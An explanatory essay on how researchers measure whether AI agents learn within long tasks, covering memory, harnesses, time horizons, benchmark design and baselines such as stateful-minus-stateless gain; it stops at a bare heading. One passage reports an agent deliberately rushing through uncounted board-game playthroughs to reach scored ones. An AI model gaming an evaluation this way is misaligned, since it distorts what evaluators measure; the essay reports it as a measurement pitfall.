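# Measuring whether AI agents learn within a task over long horizons

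## What learning within a task means and why it is hard to see

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It takes an action through a tool (running a command, editing a file, querying a database), sees the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Companies and researchers now set agents to work for hours or days at a time, and an agent's results may well improve over that period. Sometimes they improve because the agent learned something from the work, such as how the code is organised or which experiments fail, and used it later. Improvement can also have other causes, and the two cases can look identical to an observer.

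### Where an agent can keep what it learns

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training and normally stop adjusting before release. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk, the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa says that developers usually train a model for weeks or months and then deploy a frozen copy, and that any later adaptation happens in the text the model reads. That text has a size limit, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory and puts text into the window.

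The team behind *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional assignments, writes this down compactly. A learner consists of weights θ and a persistent state s, which the harness keeps and which holds memories, skills and other retained information. An update U takes in the latest experience e and returns a new pair. When the weights are frozen, the update is

U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

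so everything the agent has learned lies in the change from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. This has a very practical consequence. An experimenter can erase s and leave θ alone, which is like making an employee forget the past month and nothing else. Nobody can do that to a person, and most of the experiments on learning in agents depend on it.

The context window is the most direct place to keep a lesson and also the least durable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in a guide for programmers that a model recalls information from its window less accurately as the window fills, well before it reaches the limit. When the window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent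 had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. The window's contents are also lost when a session ends. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers on long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

Notes and files outlast a session, but they help only if the agent wrote down the useful information and later opens the file. A memory store automates part of this. Mem0, one of the systems tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), extracts memories at every step and adds the ten most relevant ones to the model's context at the next.

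Because so much of this depends on the harness, a result about learning applies to a model and its harness together, and can change when either does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Without the resets, someone plotting the model's progress over a long run might have concluded that it had stopped learning.

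### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

An agent learns within a task if, at some point in the work, it does better than the same agent would have done at that point with its accumulated state wiped. "The same agent" means one with the same weights, harness, instructions and time allowance. Saying that an agent has learned is therefore a causal claim about the effect of its earlier experience. That effect can also be negative, because an agent can carry a wrong lesson forward and do worse.

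The definition does not specify what "better" means. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, with a default limit of 30 minutes each, and compared runs that kept the agent's session and files with runs that started afresh on every problem. A quarter of the way into the time budget, the agents that kept their session and files led by an average of 24.0 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Most of these figures rest on a single pair of runs, so the small final difference is weak evidence either way. But an agent that reaches a good solution sooner and ends with the same score has learned if "better" means faster, though not if it means a higher final score.

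People also use the word "improvement" for three rather different situations.

One kind of learning is improvement during a single long task, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that the agent can understand only if it remembers the earlier ones. This learning is easily confused with progress on the task. A half-built program scores better than an empty folder, but the agent that built it may not have become any better at programming. *Continual Learning Exam* makes a related point that persistent state lets agents continue a workflow, but this does not by itself establish that they have become more capable.

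Another kind of learning within a task is improvement over repeated attempts at the same problem, as when an agent plays one game fifty times. Every attempt starts from the same position, so progress through the task can no longer be mistaken for learning. However, luck can be, since the best of fifty scores will tend to beat the first even if the agent remembers nothing.

An agent can also improve over a sequence of related problems, where the answers differ and only something general can carry over. In one sequence that Asawa and colleagues built, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The designers gave the columns obscure names and stored prices in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. An agent that has worked this out can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway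 through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes false. Researchers call such a change concept drift.

### The new employee

Someone who joins a software company faces much the same difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked outside contractors to fix problems in one of METR's own code repositories. One problem took a maintainer, who knew the code, 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. On the four problems with a time for both, the maintainers were roughly 5 to 18 times faster. Four problems is a very small sample, and part of the difference may be skill, but the contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools the repository used, so the gap gives some idea of how much there is to learn in a new codebase.

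Suppose a new engineer closes three tickets in her first week and nine in her fifth. She may have learned the codebase, or the fifth week's tickets may have been easier. If she had instead closed nine in her first week, she would have had hardly any time to learn, so the high score would mostly reflect the ability she arrived with. Asawa and colleagues make both points about agents, noting that a rising score is a reliable sign of learning only when the problems are equally hard, and that a generally strong system may score high without learning at all, while a weaker one improves from a lower base. Conversely, if the tickets get harder each week, a flat count may hide a good deal of learning.

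Even with tickets of equal difficulty, there are rival explanations for the nine:

- *Prior knowledge:* she had used the same framework in an earlier job, as a model may have met the same library, game or dataset in training.
- *More tries:* she had time to submit patch after patch until one passed the tests, and the count shows only the one that passed.
- *Lookup of stored answers:* she found last year's fix for the same fault in the repository's history and pasted it in.

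Each of these needs its own control. For the main question, the manager would need someone with the same education and talent who starts in week five and takes the same tickets. With an agent, the experimenter can create this control by starting a second copy with its memory wiped, giving it the same problem, and subtracting its result from the original's. Asawa and colleagues call the difference the gain.

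Standard benchmarks do not include this subtraction, because in a sense they test only the twin. As Asawa says in the talk that Snorkel AI published, evaluators give a model one problem, then another, and treat it as "amnesic" in between. Treating the problems as independent lets evaluators average the results into a single number, but that number can't show whether work on the first nine problems would have helped with the tenth.

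### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Learning within a task matters little when the task takes twenty minutes, because a competent agent already knows what it needs. On a task of several weeks, we would expect a human worker to learn a great deal along the way, and people disagree about what happens to an agent that can't.

Patel made the pessimistic case in a 2025 essay. By his estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated them five out of ten and was bothered that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over many months, and he saw no way to give a model feedback that would have the same effect. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written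 notes to play from. He granted that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He doubted that longer context windows and summaries would solve the problem, because he expected a text summary to lose most of the tacit knowledge. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work. In a December 2025 follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected the ability to arrive gradually and reach the human level in perhaps another five to ten years.

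Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not high on the list of complaints from users of coding agents. A person might take six months to understand a codebase, he said, but a model can read it into its context. He described learning in context as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job, but pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that broad training and long contexts together might be enough for most of the economic effect, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase is an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. He also mentioned reports that models get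 worse with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later serves, and that making contexts longer is an engineering problem.

Neither man's evidence is strong. Patel generalises from his own attempts with the models of early 2025, and Amodei sells the product in question. But they disagree less than it sounds. Both accept that models learn in context, and they differ over how much of what a worker needs to know already exists in a form that an agent can read. When it does, as in a well-kept repository, a wiped agent can recover what it needs in minutes by reading, so the gain from experience might be close to zero without this being a problem. But some knowledge is created only by doing the work, such as an employer's corrections or a dead end that no one wrote up. Wiping the agent destroys any of this knowledge that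 it hasn't saved elsewhere, and the agent has to find it again. We can measure how common work that creates such knowledge is, and how well agents retain the knowledge over weeks.

### What a time horizon shows

It is tempting to think that somebody already has measured it, since the best-known statistic about long tasks has been rising for years. Kwa and colleagues defined the 50% time horizon of a model as the length of task, in the time that a skilled human takes, that the model completes half of the time. They timed people on most of about 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted for each agent the curve

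p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the horizon. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, not to how long the agent works. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors, lists this confusion first among the misreadings. When agents succeed, they are usually much faster than people. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, attributes this to agents taking fewer actions, often writing the code in one go and needing to look up fewer things, which reflects prior knowledge. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human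 attempts and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Some of the human hours that make a task long are thus spent on recall and study that a well-trained model can skip, so a model could lengthen its horizon just by knowing more.

The design of the tasks also hides learning. METR makes them self-contained, so that people and agents both start without context, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. The evaluators launch six independent runs per task, and no run passes anything on to the next. An agent may well learn during a run, by trying a repair and seeing it fail, but the score records only whether it succeeded in the end. Stringing tasks together does not help, because METR counts a thousand one-hour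 mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stresses that the parts of real jobs, by contrast, are bundled together and hard to separate.

Kwa and colleagues had learning in mind when they chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the horizon to forecast. New employees begin to finish their onboarding around then, so they reasoned that an AI with a one-month horizon could be capable of acquiring context as an employee does. The existing tasks can't test this conjecture about what month-long work requires, because they need little context. The METR note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because every task in the suite is self-contained while most month-long human work involves collaboration. The estimates are already imprecise at much shorter horizons. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours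 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Since May 2026 the tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

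## Choosing a task that leaves something to learn

METR's self-contained tasks work well for measuring ability but poorly for measuring learning. Suppose an experimenter gives an agent ten such tasks in a row, gives the same tasks to a second copy whose memory is wiped before each one, and finds that both copies score the same. The agent may be a poor learner, or the first nine tasks may have contained nothing that would help with the tenth, and the experimenter can't tell which from the scores. The experimenter therefore needs to choose a task in which earlier work can help with later work.

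Asawa and colleagues admit a task to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three criteria. Any system's initial score must be well below the achievable maximum, a gap they call headroom. The instances must share latent structure, meaning regularities that the agent can exploit but is not told about. There must also be a learning mechanism, so that work on early instances produces observations, such as error messages or failed tests, that are useful on later ones. These criteria only partly imply two other properties, which need separate checks. The model should not have seen the answer in training, and there should be some evidence that a person or a program can learn the task in the time allowed.

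### Novelty

Contamination occurs when test material appears in a model's training data. AlRashed, Wang and Orabona's *Cards Against Contamination* cites recent studies that found 25–50% of evaluation datasets in training corpora. It adds that game benchmarks have the same problem because most use popular games such as chess, whose best strategies anyone can find online.

Contamination can make an agent appear to learn, as well as raising its first score. The agent may need several attempts to recognise which of the things it already knows applies, and meanwhile its scores will rise just as a learner's would. This is the main objection that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise to earlier benchmarks in *Learn2Play Bench*, a set of 20 text games with hidden rules. When an agent improves on a familiar task, they argue, we do not know whether it discovered a rule or recalled one from training.

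A simple check is to ask the model, without its tools, for the facts the task is supposed to teach, such as which file holds a function or what a game's hidden rule is. A correct answer is enough to reject the task, but a wrong one is weaker evidence that the model has something to learn, because a model may recall a fact only once it sees the material around it.

### Headroom

Headroom is the best possible score minus the score an agent earns when its memory is wiped before every instance. The wiped score can be calculated from the results of Asawa and colleagues by subtracting gain from reward. On the database task from the previous section, the twelve systems they tested earned between 3.5 and 8.2 points out of 40 with their memory wiped. On another task, in which agents fix 19 bugs in two open-source Python projects, they earned between 5.9 and 10.0 out of 19, so this task leaves proportionally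 less to gain from experience. Each score comes from a single pass, so small differences between systems mean little.

The maximum score needs as much care as the starting score. The bug-fixing task awards full marks only to an agent that solves every bug in one action, and the database task only to an agent that answers every question without running an exploratory query. Nobody could do either, so agents have less room to improve than the scores suggest. A better maximum is the score of someone who already knows the hidden structure. For a poker task in the same benchmark, the designers simulated an expert who knows each opponent's fixed strategy but cannot see the hidden cards, and used that expert's profit as the maximum. Li and colleagues support the maximum score with a solver or a proof in 14 of their 20 games, and with partial proofs or estimates in the other six.

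Headroom also disappears as models improve, sometimes abruptly. Epoch AI had to ban a card from its board-game benchmark, described below, after one new model used the card to bypass much of the game's difficulty. Experimenters should therefore measure headroom again for every new model.

A task can also have too much headroom. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent has to pass each of five levels before it sees the next. When agents had two submissions per level, the median configuration passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. Few agents reached the later levels, where lessons from the earlier ones would have been most useful, so the later levels provide little evidence about learning.

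### Why chaining benchmark items does not work

Asawa and colleagues argue that their criteria rule out building a long sequence by stringing together items from an existing benchmark. Benchmark designers choose items to be diverse and independent, and the items test abilities that the model acquired in training. An agent that solves one item learns nothing about the next, however good its memory is. A ranking of models on such a sequence would therefore mostly reflect their prior ability.

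Their bug-fixing task uses issues from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark of real software bugs, but the designers filtered them heavily. They took issues from only two repositories, dropped those with a very short description or a trivial patch, and kept for each repository a run of consecutive issues spanning at most 365 days, with no gap longer than 120 days. The agent therefore works on nearly the same code from one issue to the next and can remember where the core logic is and which test commands work. Filtering can't ensure that the code is new to the model, though, because the code is public and the model may have trained on it.

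*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) takes this approach much further. Its designers collected about 30,000 tasks, used a language model to filter them and identify the skills each one requires, and arranged 500 of them, with human review, into five streams of 100. This takes much less work than writing 500 tasks by hand. But a skill that recurs across thousands of collected tasks is probably common, so a strong model may already have it. Asawa and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks organised around general skills such as named database and shell commands. An agent that gains nothing on such a stream may have had nothing left to learn.

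Designers also need to separate knowledge that carries over from work that carries over. *Continual Learning Exam* links its levels through five kinds of connection: tools and skills, strategy, the user's preferences, professional rules, and data dependency, where a later assignment needs a file or finding from an earlier one. An agent that loses the file will fail the later assignment, but this only shows that it needed the file. The benchmark lets experimenters avoid this problem by starting at a later level with the earlier files supplied.

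To check for shared structure, a designer can list each fact that should carry over, the instance where an agent could find it, and the later instances where it would save work. If the list is short, the task is a series of separate problems. The designer can then give the list to a fresh agent. If the agent's score hardly improves, something other than knowledge may be holding it back. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test of this kind on EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. A strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives out of a possible 21. The researchers considered this gain modest, but a later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect, so a weak result can also mean that the guide was poor.

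### Feedback that informs the next attempt

An agent has little to learn from if it never finds out what went wrong, or if the feedback is too vague. In one of the sequences built by Asawa and colleagues, an agent forecasts furniture sales for a fictional retailer and receives one composite score for 75 forecasts. In a run shown in their paper, the agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales in New York, and forecast flat demand there for one bed frame. It then scored 0.936, decided it had underestimated sales there, and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure to hold on to earlier evidence, which seems fair. But the agent could not tell from a single score which of the 75 forecasts were wrong, and it saw the past sales of only one shop at a time.

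Feedback can be too generous as well, because an agent that receives the correct answer can copy it. In *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent that fails a submission sees which category of the marking scheme it failed, but not the individual criteria or the reference answers. Li and colleagues made the games in Learn2Play Bench deterministic, so the same actions in the same game always have the same result. An agent can then trust a single observation, which makes learning easier to measure but also makes the learning itself easier than in most jobs.

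### A worked example

The database task shows how these properties fit together. Asawa and colleagues sampled 50,000 products from each of three Amazon categories (Office Products, Electronics and Musical Instruments) and put them with their reviews into one database of ten tables. A domain expert wrote the questions by hand. For a correct answer after *q* exploratory queries, the agent receives

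r = 1 − q/15

and for a wrong answer it receives nothing. By exploring, it can discover that:

- the column `prc` holds prices and `vrf` marks verified purchases;
- Electronics is group `g2`, with its reviews in `g2_reviews`;
- only Electronics has its prices in cents;
- Electronics has no table of product attributes, and Musical Instruments has no table of subcategories;
- one column in Office Products is a decoy, an out-of-date average rating that covers only 30% of the rows.

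The eighth question asks for the number of verified purchases in Electronics. An agent that noted the first two facts needs one query, which counts the rows of `g2_reviews` where `vrf` equals 1, and it earns 14/15, or 0.93. The paper estimates that an agent whose memory was wiped would need two or three queries to find the same facts again, for a reward of 0.87 or 0.80. In the paper's simplified illustration, a learning agent needs a quarter as many queries by the tenth question as at the start. An agent that started at eight queries would then need two, and its reward per question would rise from 0.47 to 0.87.

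The saving on any one question is fairly small, and avoiding errors can be worth much more. A wiped agent that mistakes cents for dollars will report an average price a hundred times too high and lose the whole reward, however few queries it used. The plotted reward curves fit this explanation, since the wiped agent's reward often drops to zero. The gain on this task therefore mixes speed and accuracy, and an experimenter who wants to know which improved has to record query counts and correct answers separately.

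The migration comes after question 20. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays. In Musical Instruments, the designers split each review's date into a year and a month and blanked out 30% of the original values. They also renamed its attributes table, deleted some of the rows, and added a new table to replace it. Office Products gets a new column for verified purchases that is 70% full. An agent can notice some of these changes quickly, because querying a missing table returns an error. Others cause no error. For example, the old price query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated number. We should therefore expect a learner's query count to rise at question 21 and then fall again, and an agent that trusts outdated notes could do worse than a wiped one.

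### Four ways to make a task unfamiliar

**Obscure existing material.** Epoch AI picked Earthborne Rangers partly because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also has a depth that would take a designer years to create. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, one playthrough of the tested segment takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastery can take dozens of playthroughs. However, outsiders can't inspect the training data to check whether it includes the game. Epoch AI notes that the limits of training data have become harder to know as companies spend billions of dollars on it, and thinks it plausible that focused training would raise scores on this game.

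**Newly invented rules.** AlRashed and colleagues wrote a new two-player trading card game, and Li and colleagues wrote 20 game templates that produce different instances from different random seeds. A model trained before a game was written cannot have read about it. Inventing a game takes more work, because the designer has to balance it and work out its best score. The games also become less novel once they are published. Fresh seeds change the characters, the layout or the parameters of a rule, but a model that has trained on the published games will know what sort of rule to look for. Invented games are also artificial. Epoch AI considers learning a game a reasonable proxy for learning a job, because both involve figuring something out from scratch. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that agents that learn games quickly also learn jobs quickly.

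**Rules that contradict common sense.** In one of the games by Li and colleagues, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and hard work does not. Prior knowledge is misleading here, so an agent that ends up playing well almost certainly learned from the game's responses. However, the score also depends on how readily the agent gives up an assumption that would be correct in a real office, so a low score may partly reflect good judgement about ordinary life. I would not use these games alone to predict how an agent will learn at work.

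**Altered versions of familiar things.** The database task uses real products and reviews, and its oddities (mixed units, half-finished migrations, stale columns) occur in real databases. This makes it the most realistic of the four approaches, but the unaltered parts are already familiar to the model. A good model will guess that `prc` means price, so the abbreviations add little novelty, but it can't guess that only one category stores prices in cents. The task therefore tests learning mostly through facts that can't be guessed, and adding too many of them would turn realistic database work into a puzzle.

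Real material that has been altered seems the best choice for testing a claim about learning at work, with the questions open to inspection by someone who knows the work. Invented rules are better when the main worry is contamination.

### Evidence that the task can be learned

An agent's failure to improve is informative only if the task left room for improvement. Asawa and colleagues rely mainly on expert judgement to check this. Two authors check each task against the criteria, and then two or three specialists in the field independently review its specification. They judge whether the workflow is realistic, whether early steps yield knowledge that later steps need, and whether performance would improve enough within the length of the task to be measurable above the noise. A task must pass on all three counts to be accepted. Each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours per review cycle.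 *Continual Learning Exam* adds an automated stage, in which a review agent looks for leaked answers and weak links between levels and then attempts the task. Two randomly chosen human reviewers must then both accept the task.

A task can measure learning only if the agent can infer its structure from the material it receives, and one of the sequences built by Asawa and colleagues may not meet this condition. In Cohort Studies, the agent reads five studies of a fictional disease, each with a biased sample and its own column names, and predicts survival for 36 groups of patients. Experts judged the structure learnable, but no system they tested extracted it. Asawa and colleagues think that spurious correlations misled the agents. However, the agent receives no score between instances and can only check whether the studies agree with one another, which is a weak way to learn by the benchmark's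 own standard. The designers computed the maximum score from the true survival model, which proves that knowing the structure would raise the score, but not that an analyst could infer it from these five studies. Until some person or program does so, the flat result is weak evidence about the agents' ability to learn.

Human players give stronger evidence. Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game, and the average student scored 10.4 points higher in the last episodes than in the first, on a scale where 100 is the reference maximum. When Epoch AI launched its Earthborne Rangers benchmark, it had only one experienced player's recollections. It has since recruited 15 people to play at $30 an hour, of whom 13 finished, and it reports that the best human score so far is 21 out of 21. This evidence is expensive to collect because ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours at an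 experienced player's pace. Some of the recruits also already knew the game, and a high score from one of them shows that the task can be done but not that anyone can learn it in ten attempts.

### When the difficulty lies in seeing

An agent that misreads a picture can look like one that fails to learn. If it can't tell which tile on a grid has moved, it can't work out the rule for moving tiles, and its score will still be flat after fifty attempts. Comparing it with a copy whose memory has been wiped doesn't solve this, because both see equally badly. The gain is close to zero, and the experimenter may blame the agent's memory. Conversely, a newer model with better vision may appear to be a better learner.

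Epoch AI prefers text-based games for this reason. The one it chose is almost entirely about cards but also has a map, so Epoch AI gives agents a text tool that finds routes on it. Li and colleagues also kept their games to text, and they point out that scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual environments, depend partly on visual ability. However, plenty of work involves learning from what one sees, and text-only results don't extend to it. Where a task needs images, the experimenter can run it a second time with the same information written out as text. If the agent improves only in the text version, perception was the obstacle.

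### A checklist for a candidate task

1. Ask the model, without tools, for the facts that the task should teach. Reject the task if it knows them.
2. Run the agent with its memory wiped before each instance. Reject the task if the score is already near a maximum that someone could really reach, or if the agent fails so completely that it never sees the later instances.
3. Write down what carries over, where an agent can find it, and where it helps. Reject the task if only files carry over.
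4. Give a fresh agent those facts. If its score barely rises, find out what else is limiting it before testing for learning.
5. Read the feedback as the agent will see it. It should show what to change next time without supplying the answer.
6. Find a person or a program that improves at the task within the planned number of attempts. If you have only expert opinion, treat a flat result as inconclusive.
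7. Replace any images with text, or run both versions.
8. Repeat the first two checks for every new model.

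## Choosing the comparison that isolates learning

Once an experimenter has a task that leaves something to learn, they need a baseline to subtract from the agent's score. No single run can show how an agent scores both with and without its experience, so researchers use a stand-in for the inexperienced agent. The stand-in may be the agent itself at an earlier point, a copy with its memory wiped, a series of fresh starts, a copy that had less practice, or another model that began at the same level. All five can mislead, and some can make an agent that remembers nothing appear to learn.

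### Late score minus early score

The cheapest stand-in is the agent's own past. Li and colleagues have agents play each text game for *T* episodes, where an episode is one attempt from the start to the final score. *T* is 5 for most games and 10 for the hardest. They then compute

late minus early = (mean of the last k episodes) − (mean of the first k episodes)

with k = min(3, ⌊T/2⌋), so they average two episodes at each end of a short series and three at each end of a long one. They also fit a straight line through all the episodes and report its slope, in points per episode.

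Neither number needs a control run, which is sometimes impossible. Epoch AI can't erase people's memory of playing the board game Earthborne Rangers, so it compares each player's better result from the two scored playthroughs at the end with their better result from the first two.

Comparing early and late scores isolates learning only if the problems are equally hard and the player tries equally hard on both. In the launch version of the board-game test, some agents played 30 times, and only the last 20% of playthroughs counted. Epoch AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted. A line fitted through all 30 scores would therefore include four games that the agent cut short on purpose. The agent also took very little fatigue (the game's version of damage) in those four games, which could be mistaken for skill on a chart of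 fatigue. The human players also knew that their early games would not count, so their measured improvement may be too large, although Epoch AI reviewed the records and saw nobody deliberately wasting early games.

Late minus early also penalises fast learners. For example, suppose two agents each play five episodes. One works out the rules in its first episode and scores 20, 80, 80, 80, 80. The other scores 20, 35, 50, 65, 80. Late minus early is 30 for the fast learner and 45 for the slow one, and the slopes are 12 and 15 points per episode. Both measures rank the slow learner higher, although it took four times as long to reach 80. The mean over all episodes is 68 for the fast learner and 50 for the slow one, which is the right order, so it should be reported alongside the other two measures.

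Li and colleagues also ran a version of the agent that forgets everything between episodes. Because it cannot learn from one episode to the next, its late-minus-early score should be zero apart from noise. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the score was +0.3 with Kimi K3, −0.1 with GPT-5 Mini and −5.1 with Claude Opus 5. Chance and uneven difficulty (half the games change their layout between episodes) can apparently move this measure by five points, even after averaging over 20 games.

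### Stateful minus stateless

A wiped copy takes care of uneven difficulty. In the terms of Asawa and colleagues, the agent that keeps its memory is stateful, and the copy with its memory wiped before each instance is stateless. On instance *t*, the gain is

gₜ = Aₜ − Bₜ

where Aₜ is the stateful score and Bₜ the stateless score. Whatever makes an instance hard for this agent lowers both scores, so most of the difficulty cancels.

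Here is an invented example with six instances that get harder and a maximum score of 1:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Stateful score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| Gain | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The agent benefited from its experience even while its scores were falling. Its average score dropped from 0.583 on the first three instances to 0.467 on the last three, so late minus early is about −0.12, and the slope is −0.036 per instance. These stateful scores alone would suggest that the agent was getting worse. But the wiped copy's average fell much further, from 0.533 to 0.267, and the agent's mean gain over it is +0.125. The gain also grows along the sequence, as it would if the agent were accumulating knowledge. This isn't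 proof of accumulation, because a single lesson learned on the second instance might be worth more on harder problems.

For the subtraction to be fair, the wipe has to remove everything the agent gathered, including files, which are easy to overlook, and change nothing else. In the sales-forecasting task of Asawa and colleagues, the agent's workspace carries over from one instance to the next, so the agent can keep its code and even a fitted statistical model. A wiped copy has to lose these too, and the gain then covers reused code as well as remembered facts. The comparison is also unfair if the wiped copy's instructions tell it to consult a notebook that is always empty, because it may waste steps on the notebook and make the gain look larger than it should.

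The first instance provides a built-in check. The stateful agent has no experience yet, so its gain should be zero, apart from chance. If the gain on that instance is large over many runs, the two conditions differ in something other than memory.

### Normalised gain

A gain of 0.125 is hard to interpret on its own. It would be modest for an agent that started at 0.1 and impressive for one that started at 0.85. If *M* is the maximum score and B̄ the mean stateless score, the agent cannot gain more than its headroom, M − B̄. Dividing the mean gain by the headroom gives the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

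normalised gain = (Ā − B̄) / (M − B̄)

A result of 0 means that experience made no difference, and 1 means that the agent reached the maximum. In the invented example, the result is 0.125 / 0.6, or about 21%.

Asawa and colleagues take the measure from education, crediting a 1998 study by Richard Hake that compared interactive with traditional teaching in a survey of some six thousand introductory physics students. Classes start out knowing different amounts of physics, so Hake divided the rise in a class's average test score by the rise it would have needed for full marks. His baseline was the same class before the course, so his version is a late-minus-early comparison. For an agent, the baseline can instead be a copy with its memory wiped, working on the same problems.

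The stateless score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalised gain, so an error in it affects both, and it distorts the result most when headroom is small. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 with experience and 0.90 without, a normalised gain of 50%. If chance had moved the stateless score to 0.93, the gain would have been 29%, and at 0.87 it would have been 62%. The same error of 0.03 in the six-instance example would change the gain by only about four percentage points.

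Normalised gain also has a maximum of +100% but no fixed lower limit. An agent that scores 0.9 when wiped and 0.7 with misleading notes has a normalised gain of −200%, and one such task can dominate an average over several.

A weak start can also inflate normalised gain. If one agent goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and another from 0.6 to 0.7, their normalised gains are 33% and 25%, although the first agent ends below where the second began. The first agent may have spent the whole run finding out things the second already knew, and the easy points tend to come first.

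### Why the absolute score matters too

In Asawa and colleagues' results for Cohort Studies, the task about a fictional disease, the system with the highest gain also had the lowest score. The score is the information in an agent's survival predictions beyond what a crude guess provides, so a negative score is worse than the crude guess. Of the twelve systems they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most, +0.80, but only by rising from −1.58 with its memory wiped to −0.78. GPT-5.4 with its full history in context had the best score, 0.96, and a gain of about zero. Normalising the gains doesn't help, since the Sonnet system still comes first at about 16%. A table of gains alone would therefore point someone choosing a system for this work to the worst one instead of GPT-5.4.

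The absolute score has the opposite weakness, because a model may score well using only what it knew beforehand. We need both numbers, and ideally the stateless score too, so that readers can do the subtraction themselves.

To compare absolute scores across tasks, Asawa and colleagues use a second formula:

normalised reward = (Ā − R) / (M − R)

Here *R* is always GPT-5.4's stateless score, whichever system is being evaluated, so a system can't raise its normalised reward by having a poor baseline of its own. For GPT-5.4 with full context, normalised reward and normalised gain are both 20.1%, because its own stateless run is the reference for both.

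### How extra tries imitate learning

The comparisons so far count every instance or episode. Many long-running tasks instead let an agent submit as often as it likes and keep its best result, so its score can rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and remembers nothing between attempts. The chance that it has solved the problem at least once after *k* attempts is

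1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ

which gives 20%, 36%, 49%, 59%, 67% and 74% for one to six attempts. The success rate has more than tripled, yet the sixth attempt is no better than the first.

The same happens with graded scores. If each attempt earns a random score spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average attempt stays at 50, but the best of six averages 86. The forgetful agents of Li and colleagues show this effect in real data. With Kimi K3, the agent's average score over all episodes was 31.9, while its best score in each series averaged 54.7. With Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, the best scores were 17 and 18 points above the average. Comparing only the best scores would also have hidden the benefit of memory with GPT-5 Mini. An agent that reread the full record of earlier episodes had the same average best score as the forgetful one, 48.7, but a higher average score, 37.3 against 30.5.

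The best-so-far score is the highest score an agent has reached up to a given moment. It can't fall, because a bad attempt leaves it unchanged and a lucky one can raise it. On a single task its curve is a staircase, but averaging over many tasks smooths out the steps. Given enough attempts, even an agent that remembers nothing from earlier ones will then produce a curve that climbs steadily and levels off. A rising best-so-far curve is therefore compatible with learning but isn't evidence for it.

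### One continuous run against the best of several restarts

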